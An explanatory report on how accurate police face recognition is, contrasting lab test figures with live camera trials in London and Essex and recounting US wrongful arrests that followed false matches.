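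The number of strangers who score above a fixed threshold grows in proportion to the size of the database. An operator who wants to keep false positives rare must therefore raise the threshold, which causes more misses. In the 2021 results for a database of 12 million people, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of people when only one in 1,000 searches for someone not in the database could return a match. The other leading algorithms missed more than 8%.

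Even the two best algorithms' miss rates rose rapidly when the threshold allowed fewer than about one false positive in 400 searches. The remaining false positives included twins, other close lookalikes and people listed in the database under two identities. Grother and colleagues estimated that the mugshot collection included hundreds of thousands of twins. These false positives scored as high as some correct matches between old or poor photographs, so no threshold could separate the two.

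### Predicting accuracy in larger populations

NIST's largest gallery still held 12 million people in August 2026, according to IDEMIA Public Security, although Grother and colleagues noted in 2021 that some uses require searches of up to 100 million people. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) developed a mathematical model to predict results at untested sizes in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. Rocher is also one of the three Oxford critics.

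The model predicts "correctness", the share of people whom a method identifies correctly when everyone it searches for is in the gallery. It starts with a simple case, in which the method knows a few fixed facts about each person, such as a postcode and a date of birth. If four people share the same facts, the method has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one. With S(x) for the number of people who share person x's facts, including x, correctness in a population of n people is

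κ(n) = (1/n) × the sum of 1/S(x) over all n people

The members of each group together contribute 1 to the sum, so κ equals the number of groups divided by the number of people. For example, if four of ten people share the same facts and the other six are unique, there are seven groups and κ is 70%. As the population grows, more newcomers fall into existing groups and κ declines.

Two numbers determine how fast accuracy falls as the gallery grows: the average amount of identifying information, and the share of the population that falls into rare groups. Rocher and colleagues estimate both from results on small galleries, then extend the curve to larger ones. If a method identifies 99% of 100 people and 80% of 1,000, they predict it will identify about 21% of 10,000.

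Photographs of faces do not fall into groups with identical facts, and Rocher and colleagues concede that the model has no theoretical guarantee for methods such as face recognition. They rely instead on how well it fits published results. For machine-learning methods, the model's predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points for populations ten times larger than the sample, and by 23 points for those 1,000 times larger.

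They predicted that Google's FaceNet would correctly identify 62% of people from a single photograph in a gallery of all 7.53 billion people on Earth. Their data stopped at a million faces, so the prediction is for a gallery more than 7,500 times as large, well beyond the range they checked. FaceNet also dates from 2015.

Canmetin and colleagues cite this research as evidence that accuracy could fall much further in nationwide police searches, with more false matches. That is possible, but the model predicts a slow decline for FaceNet. By contrast, software that identifies authors by their writing style is about as accurate as FaceNet among 100 people, but its accuracy drops quickly in populations above 100 to 1,000. The model also does not predict results for searches where the person is not in the gallery, which are common in police work.

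### Billions of web photographs

Cuellar and colleagues report that police tools such as Clearview AI give access to more than 50 billion images from public websites and other sources. That is over 4,000 times the 12 million photographs in NIST's gallery, which has one per person.

The 50 billion figure for the web collections is a count of images, not people, and having extra photographs of a person could make that person easier to find. NIST's evidence is mixed. Storing all of each person's mugshots reduced misses in the 2018 test, but after NIST removed faulty test images in 2020, storing only the latest one gave better results.

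The effect of database size on false positives is clearer. For the gallery of 12 million, Grother and colleagues calculated that a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.25% corresponds to a false match rate of about one in 5 billion comparisons. At the same threshold, a search of 50 billion images would return about ten false matches on average. Keeping the FPIR at 0.25% in a database of that size would require a false match rate of about one in 20 trillion.

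These figures are rough, because several of the ten false matches might show the same stranger, web pictures differ from mugshots, and some software adjusts its scores to the size of the database. But without such an adjustment, a given similarity score is weaker evidence of identity in a search of 50 billion images than in a search of 50,000, because the larger database is far more likely to contain a stranger who looks that similar.

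## Why do tests of live police cameras give such different figures?

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned people in busy places, software compared each face with a watchlist, and officers decided whether to stop the people it matched. Fussey and Murray observed the last six trials from the control rooms for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019). They could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, or 19%. The force measured errors against all the faces scanned, and put its error rate at about one per thousand.

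*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the Metropolitan Police attacked Fussey and Murray's findings. The two figures are compatible, because Fussey and Murray divided the number of errors by the number of matches, while the force divided it by the number of faces scanned. If the cameras scan 34,000 faces and produce 42 matches, 34 of them wrong, the error rate is 81% of matches but 0.1% of faces scanned.

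The result also depends on which matches are counted. Operators dismissed 16 of the 42 as not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd, and 14 of the 22 they did stop were the wrong person. So 64% of stops were mistaken, while 81% of matches were wrong or unconfirmed. If all four people who got away were on the watchlist, the 81% would fall to 71%.

Even a correct match could be a poor reason for a stop, and error rates don't measure that. Fussey and Murray found that some people were on the watchlist for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers arrested them for lesser ones instead. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), the London Assembly member Zoë Garbett makes a related complaint about current practice, saying that most of the resulting arrests are for theft, not violent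 crime.

### Why most alerts can be wrong when errors are rare

The false alert share is the proportion of alerts that point to the wrong person. It depends on the software and on how many people from the watchlist walk past the camera.

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system has a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 80%, so it finds 16 of the 20. Its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is one in 1,000, so it produces about 100 false alerts among the other 99,980 people. About 86% of the roughly 116 alerts are wrong.

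The general formula, with W for the number of passers-by on the watchlist and P for everyone else, is

false alert share = (P × FPIR) ÷ (P × FPIR + W × TPIR)

The table keeps the crowd at 100,000 and the TPIR at 80%.

| Passers-by on the watchlist | FPIR | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 | 100 | 98% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 100 | 86% |
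| 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 160 | 100 | 38% |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 16 | 10 | 38% |

In the second row, the system makes about 104 mistakes with 100,000 people, so a police force could truthfully call it 99.9% accurate. The system would also nearly meet the guidance of the College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales. The College suggests an FPIR below one in 1,000 in most operations.

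Someone who isn't on the watchlist can use the FPIR to judge the risk of a false alert when walking past the camera. An officer who has just received an alert needs the false alert share to judge how likely the alert is to be right.

### London's figures after the trials

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police later asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test their software, made by the Japanese company NEC. The forces already knew from NIST's tests that the algorithm performed well and wanted to understand how it worked in operation, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*. NPL (2023) therefore used footage from real police deployments as well as stored photographs.

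The certification company AI CERTs reports that NPL projected one false alert per 6,000 people, with a watchlist of 10,000 images and a threshold of 0.60. In the example with 20 watchlist members in the crowd, that rate would produce about 17 false alerts, alongside 16 correct ones. About half the alerts would be wrong, even though the FPIR is one-sixth of the guidance's limit.

The force's more recent record is far better. *The Watching Cut*, a newsletter post by morganhalewriter, cites police figures of ten false alerts out of 2,077 in the year to September 2025. That is 0.5%, compared with the 81% of matches in the trials that nobody could confirm. Better software, a stricter threshold, and more wanted people in the crowd would each lower the share of false alerts, but we can't separate their effects using these totals.

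### One product with four very different results

Essex Police began using live cameras in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. Four figures for Corsight's software appear in the debate about the force's cameras:

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | US Department of Homeland Security trial, 2022 | Share of volunteers correctly matched in a staged setting |
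| 0.0006 | Corsight, citing NIST's 2022 tests | Largest gap in false match rate between four groups |
| 89% | NPL, published in 2026 | TPIR on street footage from 2022 |
| 50.7% | University of Cambridge, 2025 | TPIR in a live street test in Essex |

The 99.8% and 0.0006 figures come from the supplier. Essex Police repeated them in its *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), a document that public bodies use to show they have considered whether a policy could discriminate. Jennings is the senior officer who authorises the force's deployments.

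The 99.8% is a "matching" rate. It is higher than the 97.4% that the best complete system achieved with pairs of people in the department's 2022 trial, presumably because it leaves out people whose faces the cameras failed to capture. On a street, failing to capture a wanted person's face means missing that person.

The trial also compared groups only on correct identifications, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*. It therefore couldn't show whether the software wrongly matched some groups more often. Corsight advertised the results as "#1 in overall recognition" and first for several groups. The department responded that it did not know what "#1" referred to.

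### Why did one test find 89% and another 50.7%?

NPL and the Cambridge researchers both measured how often live cameras on streets missed people on the watchlist, using a match threshold of 55 out of 100. Yet the miss rate was 11% in one test and 49% in the other.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused footage from NPL's test of NEC's software. The footage shows 401 volunteers walking through five police deployments in the summer of 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. NPL later used the same volunteers' photographs to test the national police database. Most volunteers made ten walks, giving 3,988 chances to recognise someone. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk, so NPL knew whom the software should have found. For the Corsight test, NPL ran the software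 on the recordings, with the volunteers' pictures among about 180,000 police photographs.

In the Cambridge test, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans during a live deployment in Chelmsford in February 2025. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives the result as 50.7%. Even if each actor had walked past only once, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

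The size of the watchlist is an unlikely explanation, because NPL used a very large one and still found most people. Some other differences are documented, though nobody has measured how much each one mattered:

- NPL's watchlist pictures were exceptionally good. Photographers took them to the police standard on the same day that the volunteers walked past the cameras. Police watchlists can contain pictures that are years old.
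- The cameras, places and seasons differed. NPL's footage came from bright, sunny days in July and August, and some volunteers wore sunhats or sunglasses. The Cambridge team used Essex's own vans in winter.
- NPL asked volunteers to walk through the camera's field of view and not to look down at their phones.

Conditions clearly affect the results. In NPL's footage, the TPIR ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% in Piccadilly Circus. But even the worst day was 33 points above the Cambridge result, so if conditions explain the whole gap, they must have been much worse in Chelmsford than on any of NPL's five days.

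Other explanations are guesses. The two teams may have tested different versions of the software, and a score of 55 may not mean the same thing in both. NPL names its version as Apollo 4. Press reports and the police's summaries of the Cambridge test don't name a version, describe the watchlist photographs or explain how the team counted actors whose faces were hidden. NPL used its log to account for walks in which the software found no face. If the Cambridge team counted hidden faces as misses and had more of them than NPL, its TPIR would be lower.

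In November 2025, Essex's data ethics committee advised the police to bring NPL and the Cambridge researchers together to work out why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). Essex Police's public summary, *Live Facial Recognition*, does not explain the difference. It says both studies showed that the algorithm "performs at a high level", but omits the 50.7% figure.

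The Cambridge result is probably the better guide to how many wanted people Essex's vans find, because it comes from those vans on an Essex street. NPL's test is better for comparing products, since NPL can run each one on the same recordings. Neither supports using the 99.8% figure to predict results on a street.

### What does a "bias differential" of 0.0006 show?

Corsight's other favourable figure, 0.0006, is the difference between two false match rates (FMRs). According to Jennings, NIST set the threshold so that the FMR for white men was 0.001, then measured the other groups at that threshold. The FMR was highest for Black women, at 0.0011, and lowest for white women, at 0.0005.

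These are rates for one-to-one verification, but a live camera compares each face with the entire watchlist. Essex's watchlists have held about 2,000 people on average. By the formula for gallery searches, a system with an FMR of one in 1,000 would flag about 86% of innocent passers-by with a watchlist of that size. The table shows the results for all four groups.

| Group | One-to-one FMR | Share of innocent people flagged, 2,000-person watchlist |
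|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.0005 | 63% |
| Black men | 0.0007 | 75% |
| White men | 0.0010 | 86% |
| Black women | 0.0011 | 89% |

These percentages are rough, but no police force could use a camera that flagged most of the crowd. A gap of 0.0006 between the one-to-one rates for white women and Black women becomes a gap of 26 percentage points.

Essex must therefore run the software at a very different setting. NPL expected one false alert per 57,000 people at threshold 55 with a watchlist of 1,800. That is about one false match per 100 million comparisons, a rate 100,000 times lower than the one behind the 0.0006. The ratio between groups can change greatly over that range, so the 0.0006 is almost no guide to fairness at the setting police use.

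The origin of the 0.0006 is also unclear. In May 2025 Computer Weekly found nothing on NIST's website to support it. In NIST's published table, the highest FMR for any group was 113 times the lowest for Corsight's algorithm and five times the lowest for IDEMIA's. At least 21 algorithms had a smaller ratio than Corsight's. The supplier's figures cover four groups, so they may come from NIST's mugshot tests, which record race, while the published table also divides people by age and region of birth. Corsight called the article misleading but did not say which facts were wrong or where the 0.0006 came from.

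An earlier version of the force's equality assessment also relied on a test of software that Essex does not use. It committed the force to a threshold of at least 0.6 because NPL had found that, at that setting, false positives from NEC's software were equally common in all groups.

### How unequal were the errors?

NPL's street test gives much better evidence on false alerts than the 0.0006 figure, although its results depend heavily on the threshold. To measure false alerts, NPL removed the volunteers' pictures from the watchlist and ran the footage again. The table shows the results with 180,000 images on the watchlist.

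| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.4% | 2.93% | 10.24% | 0.24% |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0.00% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0.00% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At a threshold of 40, the rate for Black women was about 43 times the rate for white women. The differences between groups were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below but not at 55, so NPL considered the software "equitable" at 55.

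That result doesn't establish that the groups have equal error rates at a threshold of 55, because the whole test produced only seven false alerts at that setting, from three people. The rates for each group imply that one Black woman caused five of them, by triggering an alert on about half of her walks. NPL says that seven alerts are too few to reveal differences between groups. One chance resemblance can produce most of the false alerts in such a test, and with a few more volunteers like her the difference might have been significant.

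The 180,000-image watchlist made false alerts common enough to count. NPL estimated, rather than measured, the rates for real deployments by dividing its results by ten for a watchlist of 18,000 images and by 100 for one of 1,800. The national guideline is an FPIR of one in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the projected FPIR for Black women was about one in 370 with 18,000 images, which fails the guideline, and about one in 3,700 with 1,800, which meets it. NPL therefore called the same software at the same threshold inequitable with 18,000 images and equitable with 1,800.

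The Cambridge team also found few false matches. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that four of the six people misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, four or more of the six would be Black only about 4% of the time. The researchers called the pattern "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Jennings, summarising the same study, says there was no disparity in incorrect identifications.

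The two studies also differed in their results for correct identifications. According to Jennings, the identification rate in the Cambridge test was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for white people, a statistically significant difference. The rate was also higher for men than for women. NPL's TPIR was 90.8% for Black volunteers and 87.6% for white volunteers. That gap of 3.2 points had a margin of error of about four points, so the true gap could be zero or about seven points. The difference was not significant, but again this doesn't show that the rates were equal. The Cambridge test also had many more misses, which left more room for a gap to appear.

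Essex Police stressed that neither study found excessive misidentification, which it called the central national concern about live cameras. It is reasonable to give false alerts more weight than misses. But Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that offenders who walk past Essex's cameras are more likely to be identified if they are Black. Police would then arrest more Black people than people from another group, even if both groups contained equally many wanted people.

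### The force's own record

Essex Police deployed live cameras 76 times before it stopped using them in August 2025. Jennings reports that the cameras scanned 2,586,230 faces and produced 350 positive alerts, four false alerts and 120 arrests. About 1.1% of alerts were false, and there was about one false alert for every 647,000 faces scanned.

This is much better than NPL's results would suggest. At NPL's rate, a watchlist of 2,000 people would produce about 50 false alerts among 2.59 million faces. Faces may have scored lower on Essex's cameras than in NPL's footage, which would reduce both false and correct alerts and fit the low TPIR in the Cambridge test. The force may also have counted some people more than once, whereas NPL combined repeated sightings from the same walk. And NPL's watchlist, on which a third of the people were Black, may have produced more false matches than Essex's.

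Three of the four false alerts came within nine days in August 2025, so a long-run average is a poor guide to the risk on any given day. Jennings describes the causes:

- In October 2024, staff had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph.
- On 18 August, the watchlist image was only 1.9 kilobytes, and the system should have rejected it.
- On 23 August, the image was of reasonable quality. The match scored 55.19, just above the threshold, and the two people looked very similar.
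- On 26 August, a large picture of a missing child in profile produced a match with a score of 75.46.

NPL saw no false alerts above a score of 61, but its watchlist held front-facing pictures, so its findings may not apply to watchlists with other kinds of pictures. Raising the threshold to 63 eliminated NPL's false alerts but would not have prevented the one on August 26.

Essex Police describes its record less carefully in public. It blames all four false alerts on poor-quality images, though it did not do so in its own assessment. It also gives the number of faces scanned as "more than 108,000" instead of 2.59 million. It treats a false alert rate below 0.2% as the same as fewer than one in 57,000, although 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% appears to come from NPL's result with 180,000 images, and the one in 57,000 from its estimate for 1,800 images.

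### The pause and the restart

The force has given more than one reason for the pause. Jennings says deployments stopped on 26 August because of the false alerts, but also lists a pause among the responses to the Cambridge study. In Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, a spokesperson attributed the pause to potential bias. The data protection regulator's audit, which a later trade report gave as the cause, took place in November, when the cameras were already off. The false alerts and the Cambridge findings may both have contributed.

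During the pause, Corsight told the force that it had changed the algorithm to reduce the disparity. The threshold is still 55, but the police also changed the operating point by tightening the rules on image size. A live face must now be at least 60 pixels across, up from 50, before the software tries to match it, and a face on the watchlist must be at least 100 pixels wide. These rules should prevent some false alerts, but the 60-pixel rule could also make the software miss a wanted person who never comes close enough to the camera.

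The Cambridge researchers had recommended a lower threshold. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, used NPL's results to advise against going below 50 or above 55. He said lowering it to 51 would find another 1.7% of people but might not be worth a rise of 0.23 percentage points in false alarms. That rise matches NPL's results for a watchlist of 180,000. With 2,000 people on the list, the rise would be about 90 times smaller, or one extra false alert per 39,000 people. The force might still reasonably have rejected the change, but it would have caused far fewer false alarms than the 0.23 figure suggests.

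Essex started using the cameras again in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* describes a Corsight announcement that, by the summer, 22 deployments had scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, none of them false. At the earlier rate of one false alert per 647,000 faces, the most likely number of false alerts would also have been zero, so this is weak evidence that the new version is better.

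The zero also depends on how the police classify alerts that nobody follows up. Officers approached someone after only 143 of the 173 alerts. Essex Police defines a false alert as one where the operator or an officer determines that the person is not the one on the watchlist, so an alert can remain "positive" without anyone confirming the person's identity. In London, Fussey and Murray counted a match as correct only if officers had verified it. By that standard, at most 143 of the 173 Essex alerts, or 83%, could count as correct. Essex Police's figures for 2026 also include, without explanation, one "incorrect intervention" on a day with no incorrect alerts.

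### Why police records don't count missed people

Officers can check the alerts they receive, but they have no record of the people the cameras miss. Essex's 350 positive alerts are therefore compatible with very different hit rates. If the TPIR was 89%, as in NPL's test, about 393 people on the watchlist walked past and the cameras missed 43. If it was 50.7%, as in the Cambridge test, about 690 walked past and the cameras missed 340.

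Alerts were also about 3.6 times as frequent per face after the restart as before the pause. The totals aren't enough to tell whether the revised software was finding more of the people it should, the vans were in places where more wanted people passed, or the force had changed how it counted faces.

Replaying footage at a lower threshold can reveal some misses. After the false alert in October 2024, Essex replayed its Southend recording at a threshold of 40 instead of 55. The software flagged nine people, including the five from the live deployment. The other four appeared to be on the watchlist, though staff could not be sure from the images. If all four were, the live system had found four wanted people, missed another four and flagged one person wrongly. Jennings concluded that there was no problem with the software and that the threshold explained the misses.

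That 50% hit rate is close to the Cambridge result, but it comes from only eight people. It is also a maximum, because the replay could not reveal anyone who scored below 40 or whose face the camera never captured.

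## How have false matches led to wrongful arrests?

A false alert from a live camera can lead to a brief but frightening police stop. Wilding and Boffey reported that Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, was suing the Metropolitan Police in late 2025 because officers had held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. The known American wrongful arrests began instead with retrospective searches. Software returned possible names for a face in a stored image, and detectives built a case around one of them.

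Robert Williams's 2020 arrest in Detroit is among the best-documented wrongful arrests involving a false match. His lawyers made their allegations in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The state police examiner who ran the face recognition search described it under oath in the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). Detroit settled the case for $300,000 in 2024, so no jury decided which allegations were true.

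### From a blurred still to a list of 243 faces

On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He wore a baseball cap and had his back to the cameras for most of the two minutes he was inside. Five months later, a detective chose a dim, low-resolution still in which the man's face was turned away and partly hidden. Detroit's police chief later conceded that the image was blurry.

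The detective could not have used a figure from NIST's mugshot tests to predict how well the software would handle this still. Even NIST's difficult kiosk pictures showed people standing in front of a machine.

The Michigan State Police ran the search for Detroit. Coulson, the examiner, cropped one of three images and submitted it to three algorithms. Software from NEC and from Rank One Computing, now called ROC, searched the state's collection of driving licence photographs and mugshots, while a third algorithm searched an FBI database. The two state searches always returned either 243 candidates or none. This time each returned 243, and the FBI search returned no candidates. ROC's software ranked an old licence photograph of Williams ninth, while NEC's did not list him.

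A list of 243 people is bound to include people other than the thief, so Williams's presence on one did not show that the thief was in the database. His ninth-place rank was also weak evidence, because the still was so poor that the thief could have been ninth, 200th or missing from the list. If the image had been a sharp mugshot, ninth place would have suggested that Williams was the wrong man, since the best algorithms almost always rank the right person first.

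NEC's list could have helped if anyone had known how often it included the right person for images like this one. Suppose the rate was 60%. Williams would then have had a 40% chance of being absent from the list if he was the thief, and a much higher chance if he was innocent, so his absence would have cut the odds of his guilt by up to 60%. Coulson testified that she knew he was missing from the list and did nothing with that information.

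She compared facial features by eye and chose Williams. The software's scores appeared below the photographs, but she said she did not look at them. She "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the shape of his nostrils, among other features. She did not check whether the licence was current. Williams's lawyers say it had expired and that his newer licence photograph, also on file, did not come up as a likely match. A colleague approved the choice after seeing only Coulson's report on Williams, without the two lists.

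### From a lead to a warrant

The report that reached Detroit on 11 March 2019 carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. According to Williams's lawyers, it omitted his similarity score and the other candidates. An officer who had heard that face recognition was 99.9% accurate could not have learned from the report that Williams ranked ninth on one list of candidates and did not appear on the other.

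According to the lawyers, no shop employee took part in a photo lineup, although a Shinola salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. Instead, they say, Detective Donald Bussa showed six photographs, including Williams's current licence picture, to a security consultant who had seen the theft only on video. Another detective had told her that facial recognition had already found a match. She compared the six pictures with a still from the video and picked Williams.

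Her choice added little independent evidence, because software had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the same footage. NIST's figures for algorithms do not measure how often a person wrongly confirms a lookalike as a match.

Bussa wrote in his warrant request that day that facial recognition "came back with a hit" and that the consultant had identified Williams. The lawyers allege that he did not disclose that the consultant was not an eyewitness, that the image was poor or that the licence was old. A magistrate approved the warrant in August.

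The magistrate needed to know how likely it was that this candidate was the thief. Like the share of live camera alerts that are false, that depends on how often the wanted person is among the faces searched, which no accuracy figure for the software measures. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, came closer to the right question when he said in 2020 that the technology, used by itself, would misidentify someone 96% of the time. His number was an estimate, but it is compatible with near-perfect results in NIST's tests because many police searches use worse images or look for people who are not in the database.

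Police arrested Williams in his driveway on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. He says he was driving home from work when the theft happened. According to his lawyers, the officers who questioned him realised the mistake when he held the picture of the thief next to his own face. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

According to Good Morning America, a police spokesperson said when the case became public that the department "does not make arrests based solely on facial recognition". The spokesperson also said the investigator had reviewed video, interviewed witnesses and held a lineup. But Williams's lawyers quote Craig telling the city's police board that it was "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

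### Evidence that pointed the other way

Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery in 2019, almost a year before Williams's arrest. They did so even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene clearly pointed to another potential suspect, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief supporting Parks's lawsuit that officers had knowingly or recklessly withheld important information when they applied for warrants. Woodbridge paid $300,000 to settle, without admitting wrongdoing.

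Porcha Woodruff's case is harder for critics of the police because the victim of the crime picked her from a lineup. Detroit police were looking for a woman involved in a carjacking. Their search of a gas station image returned 73 candidates, so at least 72 were wrong if each was a different woman. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) adds that the woman in the image wore a hat that hid her eyebrows, and that the picture of Woodruff was from 2019. Police placed Woodruff in the lineup with five women an officer had chosen by hand. Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent ten hours in jail.

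After Woodruff's arrest became public, Detroit's next police chief, James White, acknowledged that going straight from a search to a lineup can "taint" the lineup, because it presents the person who looks most like the suspect. Woodruff lost her lawsuit in August 2025. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but ruled that Woodruff had not shown the officer lacked probable cause. The officer had not immediately known of any evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Her lawyer said he would appeal. He also said Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

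In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who has no connection to the Detroit case, over an indecent exposure. A face search had produced his picture, and the victim had picked him from a lineup. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. A similarity score contains no information about height, so officers have to check it themselves.

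Police may have mistaken a similarity score for a probability when they arrested Robert Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles from the McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, where a man allegedly tried to lure a child. According to *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* (Waagmeester, 2026), the match was made in 2023 and police arrested him eight months later. Dillon's lawsuit, filed in June 2026, alleges that poor surveillance images produced "a 93% match" (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). If that was a similarity score, it did not mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the man.

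Dillon's lawyers at the ACLU of Florida say the warrant application also omitted two facts in his favour: the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, and a search of a licence plate database found no record of Dillon's car nearby. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the statewide search system, replied that its results "are never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. It said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause from a photo array alone, and that any officer who did so was liable. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the sheriff as a defendant, but the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) does not. The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff's office told ABC News they could not comment.

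Angela Lipps spent far longer in jail. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, while she was looking after four children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She left custody on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

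Lipps sued Fargo and a detective for $10 million in September 2026. She alleges that the detective knew she did not fit the description of the woman in the footage, and that he concealed that the search had used the photograph on the suspect's fake identity card instead of the footage. If the search did use that photograph, even a correct match might have led police to the wrong person, because a fake card may show someone other than its carrier.

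Police wrongly arrested Jason Vernau, a Miami businessman who spent three days in jail in July 2024. According to The Washington Post, the software identified him correctly, but a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau was in the bank that day to cash a legitimate cheque. Because the match was correct, even perfectly accurate software would not have prevented the arrest.

### Can police arrest someone on a match alone?

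In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that Alain Vizcay Osorio could sue the detective who jailed him, Ryan Kilmer. Police in Florence had arrested Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Uniting Now (2026), in *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, a newsletter post that draws on his lawsuit, says the face recognition software returned two different men, matching an old booking photograph of Osorio and another man's Facebook profile. The lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer settled on Osorio.

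Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He refused to dismiss the case and found that, at this stage, Kilmer did not have qualified immunity, which often shields officials from lawsuits. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge also saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

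Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that its factual allegations are true, so Meredith ruled on what the law forbids without deciding whether Kilmer did it. Other federal judges don't have to follow his decision.

The ruling is consistent with Woodruff's defeat, because in her case the police also had the victim's choice from a lineup. Officers who follow a false match with a lineup may therefore have a legal defence, even though the resemblance that caused the false match can also mislead the witness. Since the Williams settlement, Detroit's own rules have barred officers from going straight from a match to a lineup.

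### Arrests without independent evidence

The Washington Post investigated how often police skip corroborating a match. It identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 of those departments weren't detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the software's results. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, across 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

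The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments that made at least one arrest without independent corroboration. It is not an error rate or the share of their arrests that lacked corroboration. The 23 are the departments that kept and released good enough records, and some of the people they arrested may have been guilty. In Florence, where Osorio was arrested, the reporters found four arrests without independent corroboration. One person had pleaded guilty and three cases were still open. The local prosecutor defended the practice, saying officers must be able to "use common sense and available methods".

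Most departments declined to answer questions. Some denied making arrests on software results alone, but gave no details or documents to support this.

In one of the Post's cases, transit police near St. Louis searched more than 250,000 mugshots for a man whose face was partly covered by a hood and a surgical mask, and chose Christopher Gatlin from the results. The victim had a brain injury and remembered little. Body-camera video shows him first favouring another man's photograph, then choosing Gatlin after prompting from a detective. Under questioning, the lead detective agreed that this process was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. A judge barred the identification from court, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

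Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames the police. That is true of Vernau's arrest, and in every wrongful arrest the Post examined, officers could have looked for independent evidence before making an arrest. But in most of the cases the software also returned an innocent lookalike, sometimes from an image hardly fit for a search. With a strict threshold, it might have returned nobody for the poor images in Williams's and Gatlin's cases. A police force gives up that protection if it wants a list of names from every search.

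### Why the known cases give no error rate

The Post counted eight known wrongful arrests in January 2025. By June 2026, the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* reported 15 known American cases, including Dillon's. The ACLU can count only cases that become public. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists people by name, police force and month of arrest. The rise from eight to 15 could reflect more mistakes, more searches, or more reporters and lawyers looking for cases. The Post and the ACLU may also have used different criteria, since the Post included Vernau, whom the software identified correctly.

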